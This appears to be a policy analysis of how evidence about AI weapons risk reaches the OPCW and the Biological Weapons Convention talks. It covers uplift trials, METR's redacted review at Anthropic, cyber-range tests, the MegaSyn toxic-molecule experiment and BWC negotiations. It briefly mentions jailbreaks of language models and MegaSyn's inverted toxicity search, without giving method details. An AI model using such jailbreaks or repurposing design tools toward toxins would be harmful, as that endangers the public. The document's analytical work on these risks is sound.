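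Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also for SecureBio, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience to stop them. One Active Site result supports their argument. More than half of the internet group used websites and videos to learn to grow cells, a task that experts had thought would need a teacher. The other tasks proved harder than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the predicted gap between the groups was also wrong.

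The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A trial cannot measure how success in a laboratory leads to an outbreak in the world, so a delegation has to rely on judgement for that step.

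Trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and by December the newest models it had tested were more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a co-author of the trial, recommends a new trial every six months and says that the main obstacle is finding capable staff, not money. The co-author also wants trials with experts, whom the two laboratory studies left out, and warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect in real life.

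### Checks made with a company's access

Outsiders can run an uplift trial on any model they can use, but some evidence exists only inside the company. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the most detailed outside check of such internal evidence. The check covered the pace of AI research at Anthropic rather than weapons, but it shows how much a company may let an outsider see and how much the outsider may then publish.

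METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work. It concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentioned the doubling but omitted the limit to well-specified tasks.

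Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. The company could argue that speeding up rivals is dangerous, but the redactions also protect its business, and a reader can't separate the two motives.

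METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know what they are taking on trust, unlike readers of Anthropic's 2023 biology findings.

Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had passed that factor. One of the company's indicators came to 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed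 the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample.

METR could carry out these reviews only because Anthropic agreed to them. Government institutes are in a stronger position because they have secure facilities, can see classified material and do not depend on the developer for money. They still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release or without its safeguards. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup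 error had given the models extra access at the start. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating of the models' cyber ability as "Critical".

A test on a simulated network has a clear result, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't, and the institute can repeat the test the next day. Tests in biology are less clear and harder to repeat. Hong and colleagues include a December 2025 report from the same institute among studies of hands-on laboratory work, which they describe as rare, limited to ten or fewer participants, or limited to short tasks.

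### Why nobody can proof-check uplift

Anthropic has also published alarming findings that outsiders could check almost at once. On 30 November 2026 it released four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

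The proofs were written in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and stated assumptions. Anyone can run the check, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or what they stand to gain.

The program could not show whether the attack threatened codes that people rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of outside cryptographers, compared the theorem with those codes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It found that the attack did not break the two American standards, though it expected the attack to improve. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (December 2026), said much the same in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*. Because nobody disputed the result, both bodies could spend their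 time on what it meant.

OpenAI makes the same distinction in an account of its laboratory work, saying that people can check mathematics rigorously without physical experiments, whereas most advances in biology depend on them. Uplift is harder still to check because, unlike the truth of a theorem, it is an average over people and changes with their skill, patience and training. Two honest teams can run the same trial and get different answers, as the width of the Active Site interval shows. Every trial also depends on a proxy task.

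A computer can check the answers to some parts of the problem, such as the choice of materials that Rodriguez and colleagues examined. An outside body could test each new model on such steps within days while keeping the questions secret. The steps that people do by hand would still need a trial. Rerunning the Lean proofs in ten years will give the same result, but repeating the Active Site trial would take another 153 volunteers and eight weeks, and with newer models it would measure something else.

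## The OPCW's working group on artificial intelligence

At the BWC, assessing studies like these falls to whichever delegations have scientists available. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board, which has followed AI for more than a decade, and in 2025 a temporary group under the Board spent a year on the subject. The group's final report is a good record of which evidence about AI a treaty's own advisers chose to use.

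### MegaSyn, from a conference talk to a treaty document

The best-known piece of AI evidence in chemical disarmament came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the firm to its conference on new technology and the weapons treaties to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The firm's model, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For the talk, the firm's scientists had the model look for toxic ones instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules that the software rated as highly toxic, some of them known chemical warfare agents.

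Two of the firm's scientists described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, together with Filippa Lentzos, a scholar of biological weapons policy, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* is three pages long, and the journal published it as a comment, not a research paper. The article gives the number of molecules but omits the list, which would have been an information hazard.

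Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the 40,000 are predictions. A molecule that scores as toxic may be unstable, impossible to make or harmless in practice. Such predictions are still better than guesses. The OPCW's group cites a 2018 study in which software sorted chemicals into hazardous and harmless with 87 per cent accuracy, averaged over nine standard safety tests, while repeated animal tests agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. But such software does best on chemicals similar to those it was trained on, and some of MegaSyn's were new.

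The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), uses the experiment twice. The first passage is fair. It describes a commercial model that generated tens of thousands of molecules "predicted to have very high toxicity", and concludes that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals. The second passage cites the article as evidence that people could in principle repurpose safety-screening software. The group then adds, without citing another source, that public platforms make it increasingly feasible for people with little formal training in chemistry to identify new toxic chemicals. The MegaSyn experiment cannot support that claim, because professionals ran it on their own commercial model. It also covered only the choice of a molecule, which is the first step towards a weapon and probably one of the easier ones.

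The group had been more careful in private discussion. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), one subgroup noted in Shanghai in June 2025 that programs which invent chemical structures tend to produce large, vague sets that are extremely difficult to rank by danger. It added that only laboratory testing could confirm a predicted property, which limits misuse and gives inspectors something to watch for. Neither judgement appears in the final report's passages on misuse.

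The MegaSyn paper resembles a system card in that a firm tested its own product, published a summary figure and withheld the output. Unlike a system card, it appeared in a journal, had two co-authors from outside the firm, and offered the firm little obvious gain apart from attention. These differences were enough for the OPCW's advisers to treat it as scientific literature.

### Members, speakers and money

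The Director-General set up the working group for 2025 on the Board's recommendation (OPCW, 2025). He asked it to identify the risks and opportunities that AI creates for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to review six technical areas. Two of these, planning how to make a chemical and producing it in automated laboratories, are directly relevant to weapons. Most of the others concern how the OPCW itself could use AI, for instance to handle data or train inspectors.

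The OPCW counts 15 members from 14 States Parties, apparently by nationality, since their employers are in only 12 countries. Three members sat on the Board. Eight worked at universities, two for armed forces and one for a Chinese research academy. The other four worked for organisations that sell AI, data or advice: the consultancy Accenture, the AI developer Google DeepMind, the chemistry software firm Chemical.AI, and CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that sells chemical information. Accenture's Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the subgroup on synthesis and automation, which was responsible for most of the findings on misuse.

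Some of these firms had dealt with the OPCW before. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental organisation, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture as participants in a meeting of AI experts at the OPCW in April 2024. A treaty body that wants AI experts will often have to recruit them from the companies that build it, and the OPCW publishes the employer of every working group member.

The group heard 26 presentations, of which three came from OPCW staff, ten from the group's members and thirteen from invited experts. IBM, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind each supplied an invited speaker. No invited speaker came from a government AI institute, although those institutes had tested models for chemical risk and developers were relying on their results.

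The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so it is hard to dismiss the report as the product of one bloc. However, no member or invited speaker had a Russian employer, and Russia has attacked the OPCW's technical work before. The members agreed the findings and recommendations by consensus, so the report does not show whether any of them thought it overstated or understated the danger. Readers have to look for hints in the meeting summaries.

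### What Google DeepMind told the group

In April 2025 Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind spoke to the group about "thinking models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), she said these models had scored higher than experts on general knowledge and science benchmarks, and that meaningful improvements now came within weeks. Her company first works out how someone might do harm, partly by red-teaming, then tests the model against fixed limits and adds safeguards. She also presented a set of questions for judging chemical weapons risk. The summary gives no results from testing models on chemical weapons, so the group seems to have learned the company's method but not its findings.

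Several members still worried that language models could help people make or obtain chemical weapons, and some gave examples of successful jailbreaks. Iljazi and others accepted that gaps remained. Members also discussed whether current tests were good enough to catch new threats, and called for international coordination on safety benchmarks and red-teaming. This discussion was the closest the group came to questioning a developer's evidence. The final report's passages on misuse mention neither jailbreaks nor doubts about companies' tests.

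Other speakers were more sceptical about AI in chemistry. Stanisław Jastrzębski, whose Polish company molecule.one sells software for planning syntheses, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of chemical reactions fail. He said automation remained limited despite widespread claims of autonomous laboratories. Matthew Gaunt, a Cambridge chemist and member of the group, warned of hype around high-speed experiments and thought truly predictive chemical models were decades away. These views date from spring 2025, and the group concluded that no single assessment of AI stays adequate for long.

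### The use of Claude in drafting

An annex to the OPCW report explains how the group used AI to write it. Members used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to merge contributions into draft text and keep track of versions over several months. They made first versions of the illustrations with an image generator, Nano Banana, and then redrew them by hand. AI also helped with the glossary.

The annex calls the relationship "genuinely collaborative rather than hierarchical" and says it produced better results than people or AI could have alone. The group offers no comparison to support this, which is a small example of how easily careful scientists accept a claim about AI when they have enjoyed using it.

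A delegation that disliked the findings could object that a developer's product had helped write a report on the risks of such products. This isn't a strong objection to the text, because the experts made the final decisions and most factual claims have references that anyone can look up. It is a stronger objection to the choice of sources. In April 2025 the subgroup on synthesis and automation recommended an AI-assisted review of all six technical areas in the group's mandate, with regular updates for all members. Nobody outside the group can tell how far that review, if it went ahead, determined which studies the members read.

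### The sources behind the findings on misuse

None of the report's 143 footnotes cites a system card or an uplift study. Two passages deal specifically with misuse, one on synthesis and automated laboratories and the other on software that predicts the properties of chemicals. Together they draw on 18 sources.

| Kind of source | On the danger itself | On outreach and professional norms |
|---|---|---|
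| Journal articles | 5 | 4 |
| Think-tank papers | 2 | 0 |
| Preprints | 1 | 0 |
| Government drafts | 1 | 0 |
| The OPCW's own documents | 0 | 3 |
| Scientific societies and academies | 0 | 2 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0 |

Half of the sources cover how to talk to chemists about their responsibilities and contain nothing about what AI can do. Of the nine on the danger itself, only the MegaSyn article reports an experiment with a model that could design a weapon. The rest are reviews, policy analyses and guidance. The RAND Corporation's paper, for example, identifies 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, where machines carry out experiments on instructions customers send over the internet. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examines the same laboratories as a problem for export controls. The government draft is American guidance on managing the misuse of AI models, in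 its second version for public comment.

Several of the nine sources are mainly about biology. The group took from an analysis of biological AI models its proposal to test models for dangerous abilities before release. It acknowledged this and suggested that a similar approach "may be relevant" to chemistry. This is reasonable, but the report still has very little direct evidence about AI and chemical weapons.

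The group had no rule against commercial sources. Its chapter on how the OPCW could use AI cites a page by Precisely, which sells data-management software, for the claim that good data governance cuts data preparation time by about 75 per cent. The chapter also cites McKinsey and IBM. The group accepted a vendor's figure on the benefits of AI but did not use the developers' published tests of risk. Different subgroups drafted the chapters, so this probably reflects where each one looked for sources rather than a decision about whom to trust.

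Outside the passages on misuse, the report does mention the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped to fund the Active Site trial. Citing the Forum's website, it describes one of the Forum's main concerns, that general-purpose models may make chemical weapons easier to design. The group presented this as the industry's view and did not assess it.

The group may have left out system cards because they contain little about chemistry. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, reported no specific chemical tests of the company's own. The group's instructions also directed it more towards specialised chemistry software than chatbots. The Active Site trial concerned biology and appeared too late, in February 2026. But Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" in biology and chemistry that July. Both decisions covered chemical weapons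 and fell within the group's mandate, so the group could have reported them and explained why the evidence was weak.

The report does not address what developers say about chemical risk, so delegations cannot cite it as confirming or rejecting those claims.

### Whose performance claims need checking

In its report, the group calls for work with the OPCW's designated laboratories, the network that confirmed the nerve agent used in Salisbury, to ensure that "performance claims are independently verified". The sentence is easy to quote out of context, but it refers to AI that identifies chemicals from instrument readings, not to developers' claims that their models are dangerous.

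Inspectors identify a chemical partly by comparing its readings with a library of known ones, but the libraries contain only a fraction of existing molecules. AI can predict the readings for a missing molecule. If the prediction is wrong, inspectors may miss a weapon or suspect a state that has done nothing. The working group therefore wants laboratories to test each model against reference standards, so that the seller is not the only one measuring how well it works. It also wants any process that uses AI to meet the strict performance criteria that already apply to verification.

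The same principle could apply to claims of danger, though the test would be harder. A laboratory can check an identification against a sample whose contents it knows, but no comparable reference exists for measuring how much a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner. The OPCW already has secure premises and rules for protecting secrets, and could at least have its own chemists mark a model's answers to confidential questions. It would need access to models without their safeguards, which only developers can give. It would also need staff who understand AI, whom the group urges it to hire, and a mandate, since the group notes that the OPCW has none to govern the misuse of AI.

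### Engaging developers and watching vendors

Six of the 16 recommendations deal with monitoring AI and with outside contacts. The most concrete is that OPCW staff should keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI for planning chemical syntheses, especially platforms that anyone can use without an identity check. The staff would tell these vendors about the convention and encourage precautions such as checking who users are, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Appearing on the list would not count as an endorsement.

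The group also recommends partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals, and closer contact with the companies that build automated laboratories. It wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform. Authorities would depend on the companies for this information, because the queries are stored on the companies' servers.

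Most of these six recommendations would have the OPCW inform companies, including by explaining the convention to developers. None calls for developers to submit test results or hand over models for testing. The closest is a proposal that the OPCW build its own ability to evaluate automated laboratories, with periodic technical assessments and practical exercises. Chemical plants above certain thresholds must declare their activities and admit inspectors, but software vendors have no such duty. The group did not suggest creating one, which would need the agreement of the States Parties.

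Earlier drafts of these ideas went further. In Shanghai, one subgroup proposed a permanent AI unit under the Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that in September the same subgroup suggested the OPCW work with generative AI developers to monitor for misuse, in line with the work of AI safety institutes. The final report replaces the permanent unit with periodic assessments, expert meetings or focus groups, and focuses the monitoring on vendors of chemistry software. Google DeepMind's Kuiper led a different subgroup, and nothing in the summaries suggests that he weakened the proposals. Merging four sets of drafts by consensus is enough to explain the change.

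The September summary also contains a judgement that would have helped delegations put the danger in proportion. Kuiper's subgroup agreed that making and handling toxic chemicals still needed a great deal of human skill, even with automated laboratories, and that this limited "the immediate risk of misuse". The final report omits that conclusion, though it keeps the observation that such laboratories are found mostly in advanced research.

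Another recommendation is for the OPCW to repeat something like the MegaSyn exercise for defence. Its staff would explore AI tools that map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, so that inspectors could recognise a new threat before anyone used it. The map would be a far greater information hazard than anything in a system card, and the recommendation does not specify who could have access to it.

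### What happened to the report in 2026

The report is dated 3 March 2026. The OPCW published it on 11 March and called it a "landmark" in the accompanying press release, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The Executive Council, the 41 states that oversee the organisation's work, was in session that week. Under the group's terms of reference, the Scientific Advisory Board considers the findings and the Director-General receives the recommendations. The Board scheduled its next session for 5 to 8 May.

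The Director-General normally answers the Board in writing. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) came about two months after the Board had met, and treats its advice as a basis for States Parties' own discussions and decisions. Peter Hotchkiss, the Board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, who was the group's vice-chair, similarly describe the work as purely scientific and technical in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides presenting the finished report. They leave political considerations to the Director-General and the States Parties. Their slide of five main findings covers laboratories, verification, preparedness and the organisation's readiness, but has no heading for misuse.

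Before the report appeared, 39 participants from 28 States Parties attended a workshop that the OPCW and China held in Shanghai in June 2025. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records concern that AI tools for drug discovery could help non-state groups to create toxic chemicals. But most of the participants' requests were for training, technical information and wider access to AI, so that poorer countries would not fall further behind. The working group's last two recommendations respond to those requests with a training programme and a plan to pair countries that are advanced in AI with countries that are not.

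Most of the recommendations are for the OPCW's staff, who can start on some of them, such as the list of vendors, without a new treaty decision. Those that need States Parties to agree will take longer.

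## Artificial intelligence in the Biological Weapons Convention talks

The BWC's members have been trying since 2022 to create a body like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Until they succeed, nobody at the treaty has the job of reading AI research and telling delegations how much of it to believe. Claims about AI reach delegations through speeches, lunchtime events and papers from non-governmental organisations, and a delegation without a scientist has to judge those claims alone.

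### The proposed science body

At the end of 2022 the treaty's Ninth Review Conference, which members hold every five years, set up a Working Group to strengthen the convention and gave it seven topics, including verification and scientific developments. The conference also decided to develop a mechanism to review relevant science and advise members on it. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), negotiators removed more and more detail from this decision in the final week to reach consensus. The adopted text is two sentences long, and the second leaves it to the Working Group to recommend how to carry out the decision.

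The conference hoped the BWC Working Group would finish by the end of 2025. That October, the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still left the number of sessions and the closing date blank.

The draft describes a two-level body. Experts from every member state could join a Review Group, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do the detailed work. States would nominate the experts, who would serve as individuals. Temporary groups could study single topics, normally at 60 days' notice. According to CBW Events, delegations agreed in August 2026 that the Review Group would report to members every year.

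The chair of the Working Group, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, modelled the selection of experts on the OPCW's board, but the BWC has no Director-General to appoint them. By February 2026 delegations were becoming more receptive to a plan in which the science body's own chair would draw up the list for the Review Conference to adopt. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that someone would have to appoint the chair before the body existed.

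### The rehearsal in Trieste

Scientists had already tested this design, with AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, ran the exercise with the US National Academies. An online meeting in November 2023 served as the large, open group. In February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met for two days in Trieste, Italy, as the smaller committee. They endorsed the InterAcademy Partnership's report, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

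The participants came from all five UN regional groups. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, one of the four scientists who described the MegaSyn experiment, was a vice-chair, and a scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran was a rapporteur. Three academics, from Hamburg, Pretoria and Birmingham, gave the opening briefings.

The experts judged language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the treaty. They were most concerned about protein-design software, because someone could use it to design toxins, and they thought a temporary working group should study it further. They also stressed that AI produces only digital output, and that turning this output into a weapon takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. They noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and that older kinds of weapon might be easier to obtain. One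 worry was that attention to AI could distract governments from these more likely threats.

They saw "much hype" about both the risks and the benefits of AI. Their report attributes the most alarming view, that AI could be a game-changer with severe consequences, to "some experts". Where the discussion produced contradictory answers, the report includes both. Under one question it lists AI as a way to narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, and under another as something likely to widen it, noting that the first discussion had ignored the cost of using the tools. It leaves harder questions to future working groups and makes no recommendations.

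The report describes the disagreements fairly but would not help a delegate decide which side had the better evidence. It does not mention OpenAI's and RAND's first uplift trials, published only a month earlier, or Anthropic's 2023 findings. Its footnotes refer mostly to laws, definitions, earlier BWC documents and general surveys. One survey is Stanford's annual AI Index, whose 14 authors include Anthropic's Jack Clark, but it covers AI trends and does not test weapons risk. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which bars anyone from revealing who said what, so readers cannot ask the "some experts" for their reasons.

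Parts of the report were also soon out of date. In 2024 the experts wrote that protein design tools were limited because they did not scale up to viruses and microbes. In August 2026 Meyer told the Working Group about recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The experts had warned that some of the limitations they listed might ease, and a permanent body could have updated the list.

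People from 32 countries agreed on eight pages about AI in two days, which is encouraging, but they had advantages that diplomats lack. The organisers had picked them, and no government had given them instructions.

### Why delegations have not agreed

Hardly anyone in the Working Group argues against scientific advice. In August 2025 most speakers supported it, and many were frustrated that it was taking so long. The obstacles are the rest of the package and the consensus rule.

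The science body is being negotiated alongside a second mechanism, which would help members cooperate on peaceful biology and which many developing countries want most. Politically, neither will pass without the other, so a body to assess AI has to wait for agreement on matters such as who may give money to the second mechanism's fund. In August 2026, only the United States objected to donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union.

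In 2024 many delegations wanted a special conference to adopt both mechanisms in 2025. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia interpreted the group's mandate in a way that ruled this out, and the plan collapsed. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, signed a working paper setting out their own interpretation, but it made no difference because the special conference would also have needed consensus.

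A year later delegations went through the chair's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph, and after five days they had reached page 21. Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, could not tell whether it wanted to improve the text or use up the time. Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. The week before the August 2026 session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, and their communiqué named the BWC.

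One Iranian proposal would directly affect claims about AI. Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the BWC. The Trieste experts feared that AI might help design toxins, which are poisons made by living things and so fall under both treaties. Guthrie warned that if the chemical side followed the same logic, such work could escape both treaties.

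Delegations also disagree about how quickly the science body could act. In February, some wanted only a Review Conference to have the power to set up a temporary group, while others wanted the treaty's annual meeting to have it too. The first option could mean a wait of up to five years. The models in the Active Site trial were out of date within about a year, so a group on AI that had to wait for a Review Conference might begin with evidence from models several generations old.

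A proposed group on verification would cost an estimated $600,000 a year, about 30 per cent of the treaty's budget, which implies a budget of around $2 million. The first phase of the reforms might cost two to three times the current budget.

Many diplomats have little experience of using scientific advice. Various organisations trained diplomats to use it before the 2022 conference, but in February 2026 CBW Events thought that perhaps only a handful of them were still taking part in the talks. Some delegations usually have only one person available, and in August the chair had several small groups meeting at the same time.

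The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegations in a video message to agree on the report that week. He said the convention still lacks, among other things, a permanent body to assess science and any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In August the chair had set aside the hardest issues, including the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting.

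Even a successful session would not create the science body, because the Review Conference due in 2027 must first adopt the group's recommendations. If the session fails, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, thinks the whole process may collapse. In August he told delegates that they would then be back where they were in 2021.

### The American plan for an AI verifier

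On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can ...", as quoted in *Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025) on Foreign Policy Blogs. The Carnegie Endowment called the declaration unexpected. Until then, AI had come up at the BWC mostly as a new danger or a source of scientific benefits, but Trump was proposing it as a remedy for the treaty's long-standing lack of a verification system.

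The United States gave a little more detail at a 90-minute lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, spoke. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is, how it could help combat biological threats, and what this meant for the convention. Neither the flyer nor the quoted passage of the speech mentions a test of such a system.

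*A very thin gruel indeed*, a sceptical account of the event on the disarmament blog The Trench, criticises Washington for not having produced a concept note, working paper or official statement explaining the idea. Guthrie found many aspects of the plan unresolved, but thought DiNanno's presence showed how seriously Washington took it. His reports on the February and August 2026 sessions mention no American text on the subject.

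Before the event, Guthrie had asked whether the system, if states shared it, would learn from classified information that could then leak, and whether states would trust its conclusions if nobody could see how it had reached them. The second question resembles the problem delegations have with developers' test results, except that here they would be unable to inspect the reasoning of the AI itself.

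A third difficulty is that the BWC bans biological materials according to their purpose, so the same culture may be legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a weapons programme. An AI system could compare declarations, purchases and publications and flag anything unusual, but the Trieste experts thought this kind of monitoring probably could not determine intent. In the dispute over the Ukrainian laboratories, the parties agreed that the work existed but disagreed about its purpose.

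The plan also came before any agreement on what to verify. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not accepted, though it could help them collect and compare information. American delegates have been wary of new obligations. In February 2026 they wanted the planned talks on verification to cover only the first two articles of the treaty, and in August they questioned the words "legally-binding". China's arms control policy paper of November 2025 supports a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism.

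If the system ever exists, delegations could apply the standard that the OPCW's working group on AI set for software used in inspections, and have independent laboratories check the system's performance. The BWC has no laboratories of its own.

### How outside evidence reaches Geneva

A developer's findings can reach BWC delegations through NGOs, which states usually allow to address their annual meeting. The United Nations' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) set aside time for NGOs on the afternoon of 16 December, but the meeting closed on the 15th. For the third year running, Russia had objected to the arrangements for observers, and the chair had to limit the meeting to procedure.

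NGOs therefore rely more on written submissions. At the August 2025 session, the Russian delegation said that NGOs had provided more written material than the states had.

Evidence can also reach delegations through side events. The United Nations' *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists a 45-minute one at 9 a.m. on 11 December, during the Working Group's meeting. At such events a specialist can explain a complicated study and take questions, but delegations need not attend, and nothing said there enters the meeting's official record.

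UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is probably the most useful source for a delegation with no scientists. It publishes technical briefs on new technologies and the BWC. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes discussions the institute held on subjects from scientific advice to practical tools. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that reforms to the convention must cover, along with threats to agriculture and materiel. UNIDIR can summarise research, but it cannot make a company give outsiders access to its tests.

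An expert can also present an NGO's report. At Trieste, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham presented a 2023 study of AI and the life sciences that she had co-written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American NGO that also works on biological threats. In September 2026, before the last session, NTI wrote in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* that the treaty's future depends on whether prevention can match the pace of biological innovation.

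The clearest case of industry taking part is a dialogue run by INHR, an organisation with offices in the United States and Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. It brings together retired generals, diplomats, scientists and private-sector participants from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. A working group on AI and biology began in May 2024 and met during the BWC talks in 2025. The resulting paper, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), makes 20 proposals and is available on the UN's website for BWC meetings.

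Fourteen organisations endorsed the document, including a Russian university, an Indian military think tank and four Chinese bodies. None is a leading AI developer, but the document uses ideas that the developers made familiar. It calls for tests before release, thresholds based on what a model can do, and "responsible scaling programs", a phrase similar to the name of Anthropic's safety policy. It also recommends that governments involve AI companies when they draw up rules.

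INHR gives no test results as evidence of the danger it describes, and it does not name the participants, who joined as individuals. A delegate can therefore see who endorsed the paper but not which companies' employees helped to shape it. The paper discloses that Founders Pledge, a charity, funded the wider dialogue. Another endorser, Sentinel Bio, helped to pay for the Active Site trial. None of this makes the recommendations wrong, and some would reduce governments' dependence on companies. INHR proposes that governments learn to red-team models themselves, and that the BWC consider a process for giving members expert advice on AI.

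### What the speeches cite

Few public statements at the BWC about AI give any source that a listener could check.

| Who spoke or wrote | Claim about AI | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|
| Trieste experts, February 2024 | Highly relevant to the treaty, with much hype | General surveys, an NGO study, laws |
| President Trump, September 2025 | Can verify the treaty | None |
| US side event, December 2025 | Can strengthen the treaty's enforcement | None |
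| INHR, December 2025 | Could greatly lower the barriers to biological weapons | Health guidance and law, but no tests |
| Meyer, August 2026 | Has designed viruses not seen in nature | "Recent reports", not identified |
| Guterres, December 2026 | Makes destructive biology easier to obtain | None in the remarks reported |

States have also submitted working papers on science. In August 2023 delegates referred most often to papers by the United States, Britain and Iran. When they discussed the design of the science body, they referred most often to papers by Britain, Russia and Iran. Britain submitted another paper in August 2024, and the European Union submitted one that December. Russia's paper of August 2025 set out principles for the new body. At that session, South Africa spoke for the African Group, China spoke for itself, Brazil and Pakistan, and Uganda spoke for the non-aligned states,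 a large group of mostly developing countries.

Delegations in those discussions divided more by interest than by bloc. Those concerned with security wanted scientific reviews to warn them of new threats, while those concerned with development stressed the benefits of sharing science, though neither side criticised the other. Some delegates also asked for "technology-agnostic" wording, because a text that names particular technologies soon goes out of date. This wording suits a treaty, but it gives delegations less reason to argue about AI in particular.

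Guthrie's reports on the sessions from August 2025 to August 2026 record no delegation citing or openly doubting a system card, an uplift study or any other company finding. He summarises speeches, so delegations may have cited companies in the footnotes of working papers or in the closed groups where much of the bargaining took place. Still, if company findings had mattered much to the debate, someone would probably have attacked or defended them in plenary.

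Governments also make their own assessments, but mostly of one another. The 2025 US compliance report, for example, described concerns about Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins, according to The Washington Times (2025).

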